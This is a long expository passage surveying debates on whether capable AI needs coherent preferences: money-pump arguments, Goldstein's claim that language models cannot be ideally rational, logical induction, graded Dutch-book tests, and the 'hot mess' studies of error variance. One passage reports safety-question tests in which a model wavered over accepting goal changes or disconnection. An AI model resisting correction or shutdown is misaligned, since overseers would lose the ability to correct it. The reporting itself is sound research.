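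The sixth version is to follow the plan unless one prefers not to. It wouldn't help the academic, but it is close to Thornley's policy, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it would block his pump for gaps if rationality required it. He denies that rationality does, since he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan for an option that one doesn't consider worse. But he doesn't object to an agent that happens to keep to the plan. His argument therefore doesn't show that capable AI will ignore what it has turned down, which one would have to show to predict that it will lose money through its gaps.

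Rabinowicz holds that exploitation works only on agents that decide about each offer separately. He reads money-pump arguments as advice to such agents to satisfy the axioms, unless they have the self-control to choose a whole series of trades and carry it out. If he is right, reliable planning can partly substitute for coherence, so a more capable AI system that remembered more and kept to its plans might have less need of coherent preferences.

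### Replies to Thornley

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that no theorem shows that every agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Several readers objected to the title because the theorems the paper discusses plainly have something to do with coherence, but Thornley didn't mind what people called them.

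Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing steps. He would establish transitivity by charging the agent a penny for each trade around a cycle. He would establish completeness by taking any two things the agent couldn't rank and swapping them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. He would rely on the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. Thornley replied that an agent following the policy Thornley had proposed would object. He added that ruling out cycles doesn't establish transitivity, because an agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be unable to rank A and C, which breaks the axiom without forming a cycle.

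Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that made specific choices and was neither coherent nor dominated. He also pointed out that an agent can lose by turning down free money as well as by paying money out. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all its options, which makes its preferences complete, and asked Yudkowsky to imagine an agent as powerful as he liked with a single gap in its preferences. Another commenter responded to the point about free money by noting that an agent that doesn't rank apples against bananas can still swap an apple for a banana and $10,000.

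Thornley has the stronger logical argument here, because one consistent description of an exception is enough to refute a claim about all agents. But the description doesn't show that anyone could train a powerful system with such preferences, or that the preferences would last.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, raised a more awkward problem. An agent that always respects its past choices may come to look as if its preferences were complete. For example, once it has chosen the egg over the album, it will never choose the album minus $1 over the egg. Thornley agreed that an agent with a wide enough variety of past decisions would have to act as if it had complete preferences, though this might take a very long time or never happen. His policy may therefore slowly produce the coherence he says agents don't need. The agent's apparent preferences would depend partly on the order in which it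 received the offers.

Thornley had more trouble with the assumption of foresight. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A but has two cents less than if it had taken A at the start. If it had known about the later offers, it would have chosen A. Thornley wrote that he had become less convinced that advanced AI would know its trades in advance, and that there might therefore be reason to expect transitive preferences after all. This is a significant concession, because the proof that his policy has no downside relies on both foresight and transitive strict preferences.

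An agent can lack complete preferences and still be quite orderly. One commenter suggested describing such an agent as if it had a set of utility functions, picked one at random before each series of choices and then followed it. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks the first higher, and has a gap in its preferences when the functions disagree. Thornley thought this roughly matched a published theorem. He also accepted that people who build powerful agents without understanding them well might end up with something very close to an expected-utility maximiser. But he denies that the threat of losses makes an agent with gaps likely to become an expected-utility maximiser.

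Bales rejects the same argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, but his objection applies mainly to the other premise, that advanced AI will avoid such losses. He argues that the drawbacks of full immunity to money pumps probably outweigh its benefits. Gustafsson's work doesn't answer this objection and isn't meant to. *Money-Pump Arguments* is about whether certain preferences are rational, so it treats the chance of ever meeting a money pump as irrelevant. But that chance matters a great deal for predicting what AI will do.

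### The remaining axioms

Foresight also protects against the money pump that Yudkowsky built from Allais's choices, because a player who knew they would pay a penny to move the switch back would not pay to move it in the first place. Gustafsson again repairs the pump by asking for the money first. His example is someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a coin flip for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

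Suppose this person holds a ticket that gives them a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin flip, which pays $3 million if they win. Their overall chance of winning is one in three. If they reach the flip, someone will offer them a certain $1 million instead, and they know they will accept. The ticket therefore gives them a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so they pay a fee at the start to prevent the offer. They could have kept the one-in-three chance of $3 million for free by planning to decline the offer and then declining it.

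Transitivity can fail without a cycle. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because they can't taste the difference, but prefer three to one because they can taste that difference. Small charges turn these ties into a cycle. The drinker prefers one free lump to two lumps for a cent, two lumps for a cent to three for two cents, and three for two cents to one free lump. The redesigned pump then works on them as it did on the academic. If a one-cent charge doesn't break the ties, the drinker's indifference is like a gap in that small changes don't affect it, and Gustafsson uses a version of his pump for gaps.

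Continuity is the hardest axiom to defend by arguing that agents who violate it can be exploited. Someone who wouldn't accept any chance of sudden death for a second candy bar will pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death as to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. This may be foolish, but they get a little safety for their money, so the loss isn't certain. Gustafsson notes that an agent can violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms and still be safe from any money pump that guarantees a loss.

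The table compares an agent that judges each offer alone with one that knows all the offers and reasons backwards from the last. It assumes that somebody makes the offers each pump needs.

| Violation | Agent that judges each offer alone | Agent that knows the offers and looks ahead | What would prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity: a cycle | Loses money in the simple pump | Pays at the start, if it ignores past offers | Keeping to a plan against its own preferences |
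| Transitivity: ties that don't carry over | Loses money once small charges turn the ties into a cycle | Pays at the start, on the same condition | Keeping to a plan against its own preferences |
| Completeness: a preferential gap | May lose money, but nothing forces it to | Must pay only if it ignores past offers and follows the rule of caution | Remembering what it turned down and never choosing anything worse |
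| Independence: Allais-style choices | Pays to move the switch, and may pay again to move it back | Pays at the start to prevent a later offer | Keeping to a plan against its own preferences |
| Continuity: no trade-off against the worst outcome | No certain loss from this violation alone | No certain loss, but pays a fixed sum for a tiny change in the odds | Nothing needed |

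## The view that language models can never be fully coherent

Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Thornley and Bales disagree about whether capable AI will need to be coherent. Two other arguments are meant to show that a language model could not be fully coherent even if it needed to be. The first, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, is based on how language models choose words. It covers logical consistency, probabilistic coherence and preference coherence, and applies when a model answers each question in a separate session. The second is based on how much computation probabilistic coherence requires, and applies to every reasoner, including humans.

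### From likely words to sure losses

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein starts with how software turns a model's next-word probabilities into a single answer. Greedy selection always takes the most likely word. Sampling, which chatbots normally use, picks a word at random according to the probabilities.

Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model would have what he calls semantic coherence: its word probabilities would depend on what the questions mean. If "yes" has a 40% probability after "Is A true?", then "no" must have a 40% probability after "Is A not true?". Real models sometimes lack this property. A model that has learned from a text that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?". Goldstein notes that this problem was much rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

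Suppose Ann or Bob might win a race, but not both. A model is asked whether Ann will win, whether Bob will win, and whether either of them will win, and it gives "yes" probabilities of 40%, 40% and 80%. These probabilities are coherent. But under greedy selection, which always picks the most probable answer, the model answers "no", "no" and "yes", and those three answers can't all be true.

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with this, because they think a speaker may give the most likely answer to each question. Goldstein therefore turns to questions about probability. Suppose the model divides its word probabilities among three views of the race.

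| Weight | Ann wins | Bob wins | Ann or Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. Greedy selection picks the figure with the most weight in each column, which is 30% for Ann and 40% for Bob. In the last column, two rows with a combined weight of 60% show 30%, so the model gives "Ann or Bob" 30%. If it bets at these prices, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on Ann for $30 and one on Bob for $40, then buy a ticket on "Ann or Bob" from it for $30, where each winning ticket pays $100. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40.

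A person unsure which row was right would take a weighted average of each column. This gives 21% for Ann, 25% for Bob and 46% for "Ann or Bob", which are coherent.

The same thing happens with preferences. Suppose a model chooses between two of three options at a time, and its probabilities are divided among four rankings: 40% for A, B, C (from best to worst), and 20% each for B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 60%. Greedy selection produces a cycle, for the same reason that majority voting produced one among Bales's three directors. A trader can charge the model a small fee for each swap.

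A model that samples its answers can also answer the same question differently in two sessions. In the example with four rankings, the model's three choices form a cycle 28% of the time. Goldstein claims that a sampling model will violate transitivity whenever its probabilities are divided between any two rankings, but some pairs of rankings cannot produce a cycle. If the rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C, then C always comes last, so no cycle can occur. The model can still lose money, because it will sometimes pay to swap A for B and sometimes pay to swap B for A.

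### How much uncertainty the argument needs

Goldstein's result depends on how uncertain the model is, despite the "never" in his title. If a single ranking or view of the race has more than half the weight, greedy selection always follows it, so the answers are coherent. Under sampling, even a little uncertainty makes contradictions possible, but they may be rare. A model that gives 99% to the ranking A, B, C and 1% to C, A, B will produce a cycle in about one of every hundred sets of three choices. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a sampling model will be perfectly coherent across sessions, but it doesn't show that the incoherence will be harmful.

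In all of Goldstein's examples, the word probabilities are coherent, and the incoherence arises when software turns them into a single answer. For questions about probability, a developer could fix this simply by asking the same question in many separate sessions and averaging the answers. In the race example, the averages would be about 21%, 25% and 46%. Taking the most frequent choice in each pair wouldn't work for preferences, because the majorities would still form a cycle.

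### Goldstein's answers to three replies

Goldstein considers the case where the model answers all the questions in a single session, so that its earlier answers are part of the text from which it computes the next word. A powerful model that has already written 30% for Ann and 40% for Bob might treat 70% as the only possible answer for "Ann or Bob". He accepts that the model could then, in principle, be coherent. In tests, asking all the questions together nearly removes the incoherence.

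He suggests that each session might count as a separate agent, whose beliefs and desires depend on how it answered the first few questions. This resembles resolute choice, since the model sticks to its earlier answers. But a bookmaker who can open new sessions can still exploit the model.

Another reply is that a model might have coherent beliefs internally, even if its answers are incoherent. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes reading a model's strength of belief from its next-word probabilities. Goldstein objects that beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas word probabilities produce text without involving desires. He concedes that a network could contain hidden beliefs and desires that control its word probabilities, but its answers would still be incoherent.

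The model's answers determine which bets it accepts, so they are what matter to anyone trying to exploit it. The reply would be more useful to someone designing a betting system, because software that set its prices from the word probabilities themselves would avoid Goldstein's Dutch book, provided the model had semantic coherence.

The last reply is to reject his assumptions about word probabilities. A model could give up semantic coherence to keep its answers consistent. If it had answered "no" for Ann and "no" for Bob, it could give "no" a probability of 100% for "Ann or Bob". Or it could be certain of one view of the race and ignore the others.

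Goldstein answers that either approach would make the model worse at predicting text. People who say that Ann will win generally also accept that Ann or Bob will win, so a model that always rejected the second claim would often mispredict what they say. Training also penalises extreme probabilities. He acknowledges that this doesn't make either approach impossible.

If he is right, people might be able to use money pumps to take resources away from dangerous AI systems.

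### Training that rewards more than imitation

Goldstein's answer to the last reply assumes that models are trained to predict text. The forum post *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* states this assumption explicitly when it says that a language model that learns chess gets the same reward whether it wins or loses. That is true when the model learns to imitate records of games, but not when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for winning.

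In a footnote, Goldstein dismisses reinforcement learning as irrelevant. He is right that it doesn't change the basic procedure, since the model still computes word probabilities and software still picks words from them. But he expects those probabilities to remain spread out because human writing is varied, and reinforcement learning weakens that reason. If one betting price earns more than the others, training makes it more likely, whatever a human would have written. In reasoning mode, a model could also write out the three views of the race, calculate the averages and answer 21%.

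Hofweber and colleagues argue that such training can even change what a model's internal states are for. In a model trained only on text, an internal state does its job if it helps to predict the next word, even if it represents the world wrongly. When people reward the model for truthful answers, its internal states can acquire truth as an aim and so become beliefs. The norms of coherence would then apply to only some language models, and those models could still fail to meet them.

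Some evidence suggests that models can reach the extreme certainty Goldstein thought unlikely. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measured the probabilities that small models gave to yes-or-no answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% on most questions. SmolLM3-3B was much less certain about fictional subjects than about real ones, which suggests that the extreme certainty comes from how developers trained particular models. However, these questions were about facts, while Goldstein's argument concerns questions about likelihoods and preferences.

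Dragonevskiy also proves that accurate text prediction can cause incoherence. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who always asserts a claim, and half from an author who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time, and the second 20%. A model that has learned this text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is casual. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents in a casual session, then sell the same ticket back for 80 cents in a formal session, keeping 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

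This result both helps and hurts Goldstein's case. A model can be exploited even if it bets at its exact word probabilities, so reading those probabilities directly doesn't guarantee coherence. But Goldstein expected accurate prediction to push models towards semantic coherence, and here it pushes them away from it. Goldstein also attributes the incoherence to the architecture, but in this theorem it comes from the training goal. More text or a larger model would not remove it, but developers could add a penalty for giving different probabilities to the same claim.

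### Logical omniscience

The other argument for impossibility would apply even to an ideally trained model. A fully coherent reasoner must recognize every logical consequence of every statement it considers, a requirement known as logical omniscience.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit might sensibly give this a 10% chance. But the rules of arithmetic determine the digit, so a coherent reasoner must give the claim a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can therefore guarantee a profit from anyone who answers 10%, for example by selling them a bet on 7 when the digit is something else.

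Full coherence is hard to achieve even when mathematics is left out. A hundred separate yes-or-no statements can be true or false in more than a million trillion trillion combinations. Dragonevskiy points out that checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent across such combinations is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Mathematical statements in general are harder still, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement follows from the axioms.

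Greater capability therefore can't make a model coherent about everything, but it might make the model coherent about everything that anyone is likely to bet on. Bookmakers also have limited time and computing power, and they must find an inconsistency among fifty statements before they can exploit it.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues use the limits on bookmakers to define a standard that a real reasoner could meet. They imagine a reasoner that posts daily prices for $1 tickets on logical and mathematical statements, while a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes proofs.

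The traders in this market are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if its daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as the square or the cube. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if the proofs published so far haven't ruled it out.

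For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket every day. If a proof appears on day 20, the trader has never had more than $10 at risk. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

The reasoner meets the standard, called the logical induction criterion, if no efficient trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into a single fund and gives each a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third and so on, so the fund's total gain never reaches $1.

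Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 cents, there must be some price in between at which it does neither.

A reasoner that meets the criterion learns patterns well before anyone proves them. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, it learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. It also learns, before a long computation finishes, that the probabilities of two incompatible results can't total more than 100%.

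But its prices become fully coherent only in the limit of infinite time. No algorithm can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to get close to $1. Until then, the reasoner can lose money to traders without being exploited in the sense defined above. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal.

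*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* describes an odd consequence of the criterion. The prices that the reasoner approaches in the limit are perfectly coherent, but a reasoner that posted those prices from the first day would fail the criterion. A trader could stake $1 on a long series of undecided statements and reinvest its winnings each time. It could never lose more than $1, and if every bet won, its gains would have no limit. The definition counts this as exploitation, although the trader may well lose its dollar. The post concludes that the criterion seems too strong. Either way, a reasoner that fails the criterion isn't necessarily open to a sure loss.

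### Dutch books of limited size

Dragonevskiy limits how many statements a trader can bet on at once. At level 2, a trader can bet on a statement and its negation, or on two wordings of the same statement. Level 3 adds rules that connect three statements, such as "A", "B" and "A and B". Exploitability at level k is the largest arbitrage profit a trader can make by betting on at most k statements connected by one of the permitted rules.

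A weather forecast can pass level 2 and fail level 3. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the weekend:

| Statement | Probability | Probability of the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on Saturday | 80% | 20% |
| Rain on Sunday | 80% | 20% |
| Rain on both days | 30% | 70% |

The probabilities of each statement and its opposite add up to 100%, so a level 2 trader finds nothing to exploit. But if each of the two days has only a 20% chance of being dry, the chance of at least one dry day is at most 40%, so the chance of rain on both days must be at least 60%.

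A level 3 trader sells the model a $1 ticket on rain on Saturday and another on rain on Sunday for 80 cents each, and buys from it a $1 ticket on rain on both days for 30 cents, which leaves the trader with $1.30. If it rains on both days, the trader pays out $2 and collects $1. If it rains on only one day, the trader pays out $1. In either case the trader keeps 30 cents, and if the weekend is dry it keeps the full $1.30. The guaranteed profit is 30 cents on three $1 tickets, or 10 cents per dollar staked.

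That figure is also the distance between the model's probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. Lowering both single-day probabilities to 70% and raising "both days" to 40% makes the set coherent, and any other correction must also change at least one probability by 10 percentage points or more. Earlier researchers had shown that the guaranteed profit always equals this distance, and Dragonevskiy gives a short proof. No trader can guarantee a profit at coherent prices, and changing each price by at most 10 cents can improve a trader's result by at most 10 cents per dollar staked, so the guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance. A theorem from game theory shows that some set of bets always earns the full amount. Exploitability at level k is the largest such distance among the permitted groups of statements.

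*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that a similar rule applies to beliefs that change over time. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance now but expects to give it a 40% chance, on average, after the next weather report. The distance D is 0.2, and the most a bettor can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D), or one-sixth, of the model's starting wealth.

Dividing coherence into levels makes it practical to test. A hundred statements contain only 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which a computer can check quickly. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that larger groups are coherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that models' forecasts became more incoherent when the events had richer logical relationships.

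Dragonevskiy also used the levels to predict that penalising a model during training for incoherence at level k would make it more coherent on new examples at that level and below, but not at the next level up. Dragonevskiy tested this by training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against level 2 traders and then measuring its exploitability at level 3.

The prediction held for statements of the form "A and B", where the average guaranteed profit stayed at 7 cents per dollar. It failed for chains of comparisons, such as which of three people is oldest, where the profit fell from 0.36 to 0.15 cents in a second experiment. This improvement was tiny in absolute terms, but coherence spread to the higher level in all ten training runs. Dragonevskiy attributes this to coherence spreading to other statements that used the same words, even when they involved a different logical rule.

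## The view that smarter AI makes less consistent errors

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposes that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, and he suspects that this holds for AI models as they improve. He observes that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they constantly sabotage themselves. When language models misbehaved, they almost never seemed to be pursuing a clear goal of their own. Their behaviour depended on small details, such as the wording of a prompt or the random choice of words. He adds that maximising a single utility function is a very strict constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

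### Sixty animals, people, institutions and machines

Sohl-Dickstein had no objective measure of intelligence or coherence that worked for both crows and companies, so he asked people for their judgements. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, 60 entries in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also written the list of organisms. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

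He asked the first group to judge capability and ignore how effectively each entity used it. He worded the question about coherence in three ways: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as an attempt to maximise one fixed utility function, how well it fit a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The first wording is close to preference coherence in the strict sense. The third is about working against oneself, which an agent can avoid even if it has many different goals.

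Within each category (living creatures, institutions and machine learning models), the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein graphs this negative correlation but gives no coefficient. Participants judged machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. He suggests that evolution may explain this difference, since it preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it to survive and reproduce.

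The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He points out that people may mistake plans they don't understand for incoherence. For example, crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand less of what they do.

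Readers of the essay raised the related problem that simple behaviour can look coherent. An oak tree does so few things that all of them seem to serve one purpose. But an oak in a box with a lever that dispensed water wouldn't learn to use the lever, whereas a thirsty rat might. The oak isn't goal-directed in the sense that matters for the argument about AI, because it doesn't switch to a better way of getting water when one appears.

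Another weakness of the list of institutions is that an institution may become well known because it is intelligent or because it is coherent, while those that are neither seldom come to mind. A list of familiar names could therefore show a negative correlation between intelligence and coherence even if institutions in general had none.

An agent can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 units to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness rises from 8 units to 40.

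### How a better model can score worse

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in terms of bias and variance. The theory predicts that when a highly intelligent system does things its makers don't want, those things will differ from one occasion to the next. He and his co-authors tested this prediction in *The Hot Mess of AI* by measuring error-incoherence, which is variance divided by total error.

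Suppose two coding models each try to fix the same bug 30 times, and a test checks every attempt. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the right score is always 1.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average score | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bias squared | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total error | 0.80 | 0.20 |
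| Error-incoherence | 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2 | 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8 |

The stronger model fails a quarter as often, but its error-incoherence is four times as high. This is because, in the formula Hägele and colleagues use for coding tasks, error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test equals the share of attempts that pass, provided at least one fails.

Across many tests, a stronger model can have higher or lower error-incoherence than a weaker one. If the stronger model reliably passes most tests but fails the same few every time, nearly all of its remaining error is bias, so its error-incoherence is low.

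### The experiments

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial reasoning models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

Two of the benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (questions across 57 subjects), were multiple-choice exams. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions. The researchers asked the commercial models to give a probability for each option, so that they could express doubt instead of guessing. They also ran 100 attempts per question and found that estimates of bias and variance settled by about 30.

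The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks that require a model to fix problems in real software. Each model attempted the whole set 30 times, repeatedly taking an action and seeing the result. The researchers also asked safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals, and counted the answer with the desired safety properties as correct.

One of these questions asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and the model switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

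### Longer reasoning and more actions

The clearest result is that, on all the benchmarks, error-incoherence was higher for questions that models reasoned about for longer and for coding tasks on which they took more actions. On GPQA, both bias and variance increased with reasoning length, but variance increased faster. Human difficulty labels for the GPQA questions poorly predicted how long models would reason about them, though different models tended to spend longest on the same questions.

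The fact that models make more mistakes on hard tasks doesn't by itself imply this result, because variance can make up a smaller share of the error even as mistakes increase. In the coding example, error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the pass rate falls from 80% to 20%.

Hägele and colleagues also compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same GPQA question, splitting them at the model's median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

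This comparison holds the question constant, but one critic argued that it still doesn't show that the model is the cause. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long chain can make several look plausible. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers used a setting that makes commercial models reason for longer. This improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning by itself therefore doesn't seem to make answers less consistent. Instead, a model may reason for an unusually long time when it is struggling, and those attempts may produce many different answers. If so, unusually long reasoning is a useful warning that another attempt might give a different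 answer, even though it doesn't cause the inconsistency.

Averaging had a much larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If variance and squared bias start out equal, averaging 32 answers reduces error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03. This works well for exam questions, but an agent can't average actions such as sending an email.

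### Where size lowers error-incoherence and where it raises it

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, but higher error-incoherence on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long one version, Qwen3-32B, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate overall. As size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest, which produced the difference in error-incoherence.

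The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, on an artificial task whose goal was known exactly. The models learned from 20,000 recorded paths to predict each step a simple program took towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with four variables. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably.

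In this experiment, the variance came from differences between starting points, whereas in the benchmark tests it came from repeated attempts at one question. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a model that started twice from the same point would take the same path both times. The smallest models got stuck once they could no longer follow the right path, which kept their variance low.

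| Setting | Error-incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Lower |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU and GPQA questions | Higher |
| Gemma 3 (Google), four of five groups of questions | Lower |
| Gemma 3, hardest group | Slightly higher |
| Llama 3 (Meta), hardest MMLU questions | No rise |
| Small models imitating an optimiser | Higher |

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these results lean against the hot mess theory. Its author considers the upward slopes for Qwen3 noise and points out that Gemma 3 shows only a slight rise, in one group of questions. The author also finds the statement in the "Hot Mess" abstract that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings" technically true but selective.

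Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In the paper's survey and artificial task, incoherence clearly rises with intelligence, while the language-model benchmarks give mixed results. But the benchmarks deserve the most weight here, since the survey recorded eleven people's opinions and the artificial task used tiny models. The results do support his more cautious conclusion that greater intelligence doesn't consistently reduce error-incoherence on a fixed task.

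Three later studies help show what the measure leaves out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3 on reworded questions and found that larger models changed their answers less often. Reasoning mode also made answers more consistent, though much instability remained. These findings are compatible with the results on hard questions, because a model's answers can vary less overall while variation makes up a larger share of its remaining error.

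Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, looked at questions on which the most common of a model's 20 answers was wrong. The wrong answers tended to agree with one another, and on many questions they were all identical. This agreement was stronger in larger models and in those built for reasoning. The finding need not contradict Hägele and colleagues, because the two measures differ. Suppose 8 of 20 answers are right and the other 12 all give the same wrong option. The wrong answers agree perfectly, but error-incoherence, calculated from squared errors, is 0.4 because the model still varies between right and wrong.

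Shen and Yao also found that reasoning often failed to correct a first mistake. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning 26% of the time on one benchmark and 62% on another. A reasoning model's errors can therefore be quite systematic.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a trend more like the one in the hot mess paper. He compared the probabilities that Qwen3 models gave to possible next tokens with those of the larger Qwen3-32B, and split the squared disagreement into bias and variance. Both shrank as models grew, but the share of variance rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. The calculation is similar to the hot mess paper's, but this variance is across the possible next tokens at a single point in a text, and the models are compared with another model instead of the truth.

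### What the authors conceded

The critic objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which the original paper used for the share of error that comes from variance. Most readers would take it to mean that a system has contradictory beliefs or works against itself. *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability*, another LessWrong post, attributes much of the argument over the paper to this word.

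One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise label. The author also named two other properties that people might call coherence but that the study hadn't measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single response are related.

Chakrabarti's results suggest that the second of these matters. In responses that mixed true and false claims, Qwen3 models were more likely to make a false claim right after another false one than right after a true one. They were 1.08 times as likely to do so in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models were much less likely than smaller ones to make a false claim after a true one, but the improvement was smaller after a false one. A model's errors could therefore differ between sessions but be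 closely connected within each session.

Hägele and colleagues defined a model's "incoherence" in the abstract they published with the ICLR machine learning conference. Their revised paper calls this "error-incoherence". They also revised their blog post about the research. Sohl-Dickstein admitted that the original post was sloppy in parts and written much more hastily than the paper. The group first wrote that "variance dominates on complex tasks". In the new version, they limit this claim to long tasks and call it their most robust finding. They also acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, so it can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals.

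The critic also pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent, as would a rock. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this for the broken model but thought the measure was undefined for a rock, which has no training objective to compare its behaviour with. The broken model shows that low error-incoherence is not evidence of intelligence or goals.

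The two sides also disagreed about why one should expect incoherence. The paper argues that a language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and that only a tiny fraction of all such systems pursue a fixed objective. The critic replied that an equally tiny fraction produce grammatical English, yet developers train models to do so. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that any such property takes hard work to achieve. But AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long and difficult tasks. He answered that they are trying to reduce total error, without trying to control how much of it is bias and how much is variance.

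The paper's other reason is more persuasive. Small random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions are hard to undo. Noticing and repairing mistakes is therefore very important, and models can now complete much longer tasks than they could at the time of the experiments.

### What follows for exploitation

Error-incoherence is a poor guide to how much money a model could lose. Suppose a fair price for a ticket is 50 cents, and a model will buy or sell at whatever price it names. An older model names 60 cents in half its sessions and 80 in the other half, while a newer model names 47 cents in half and 57 in the other half. The newer model's error-incoherence is about 0.86, compared with 0.2 for the older model, even though its prices are closer to fair.

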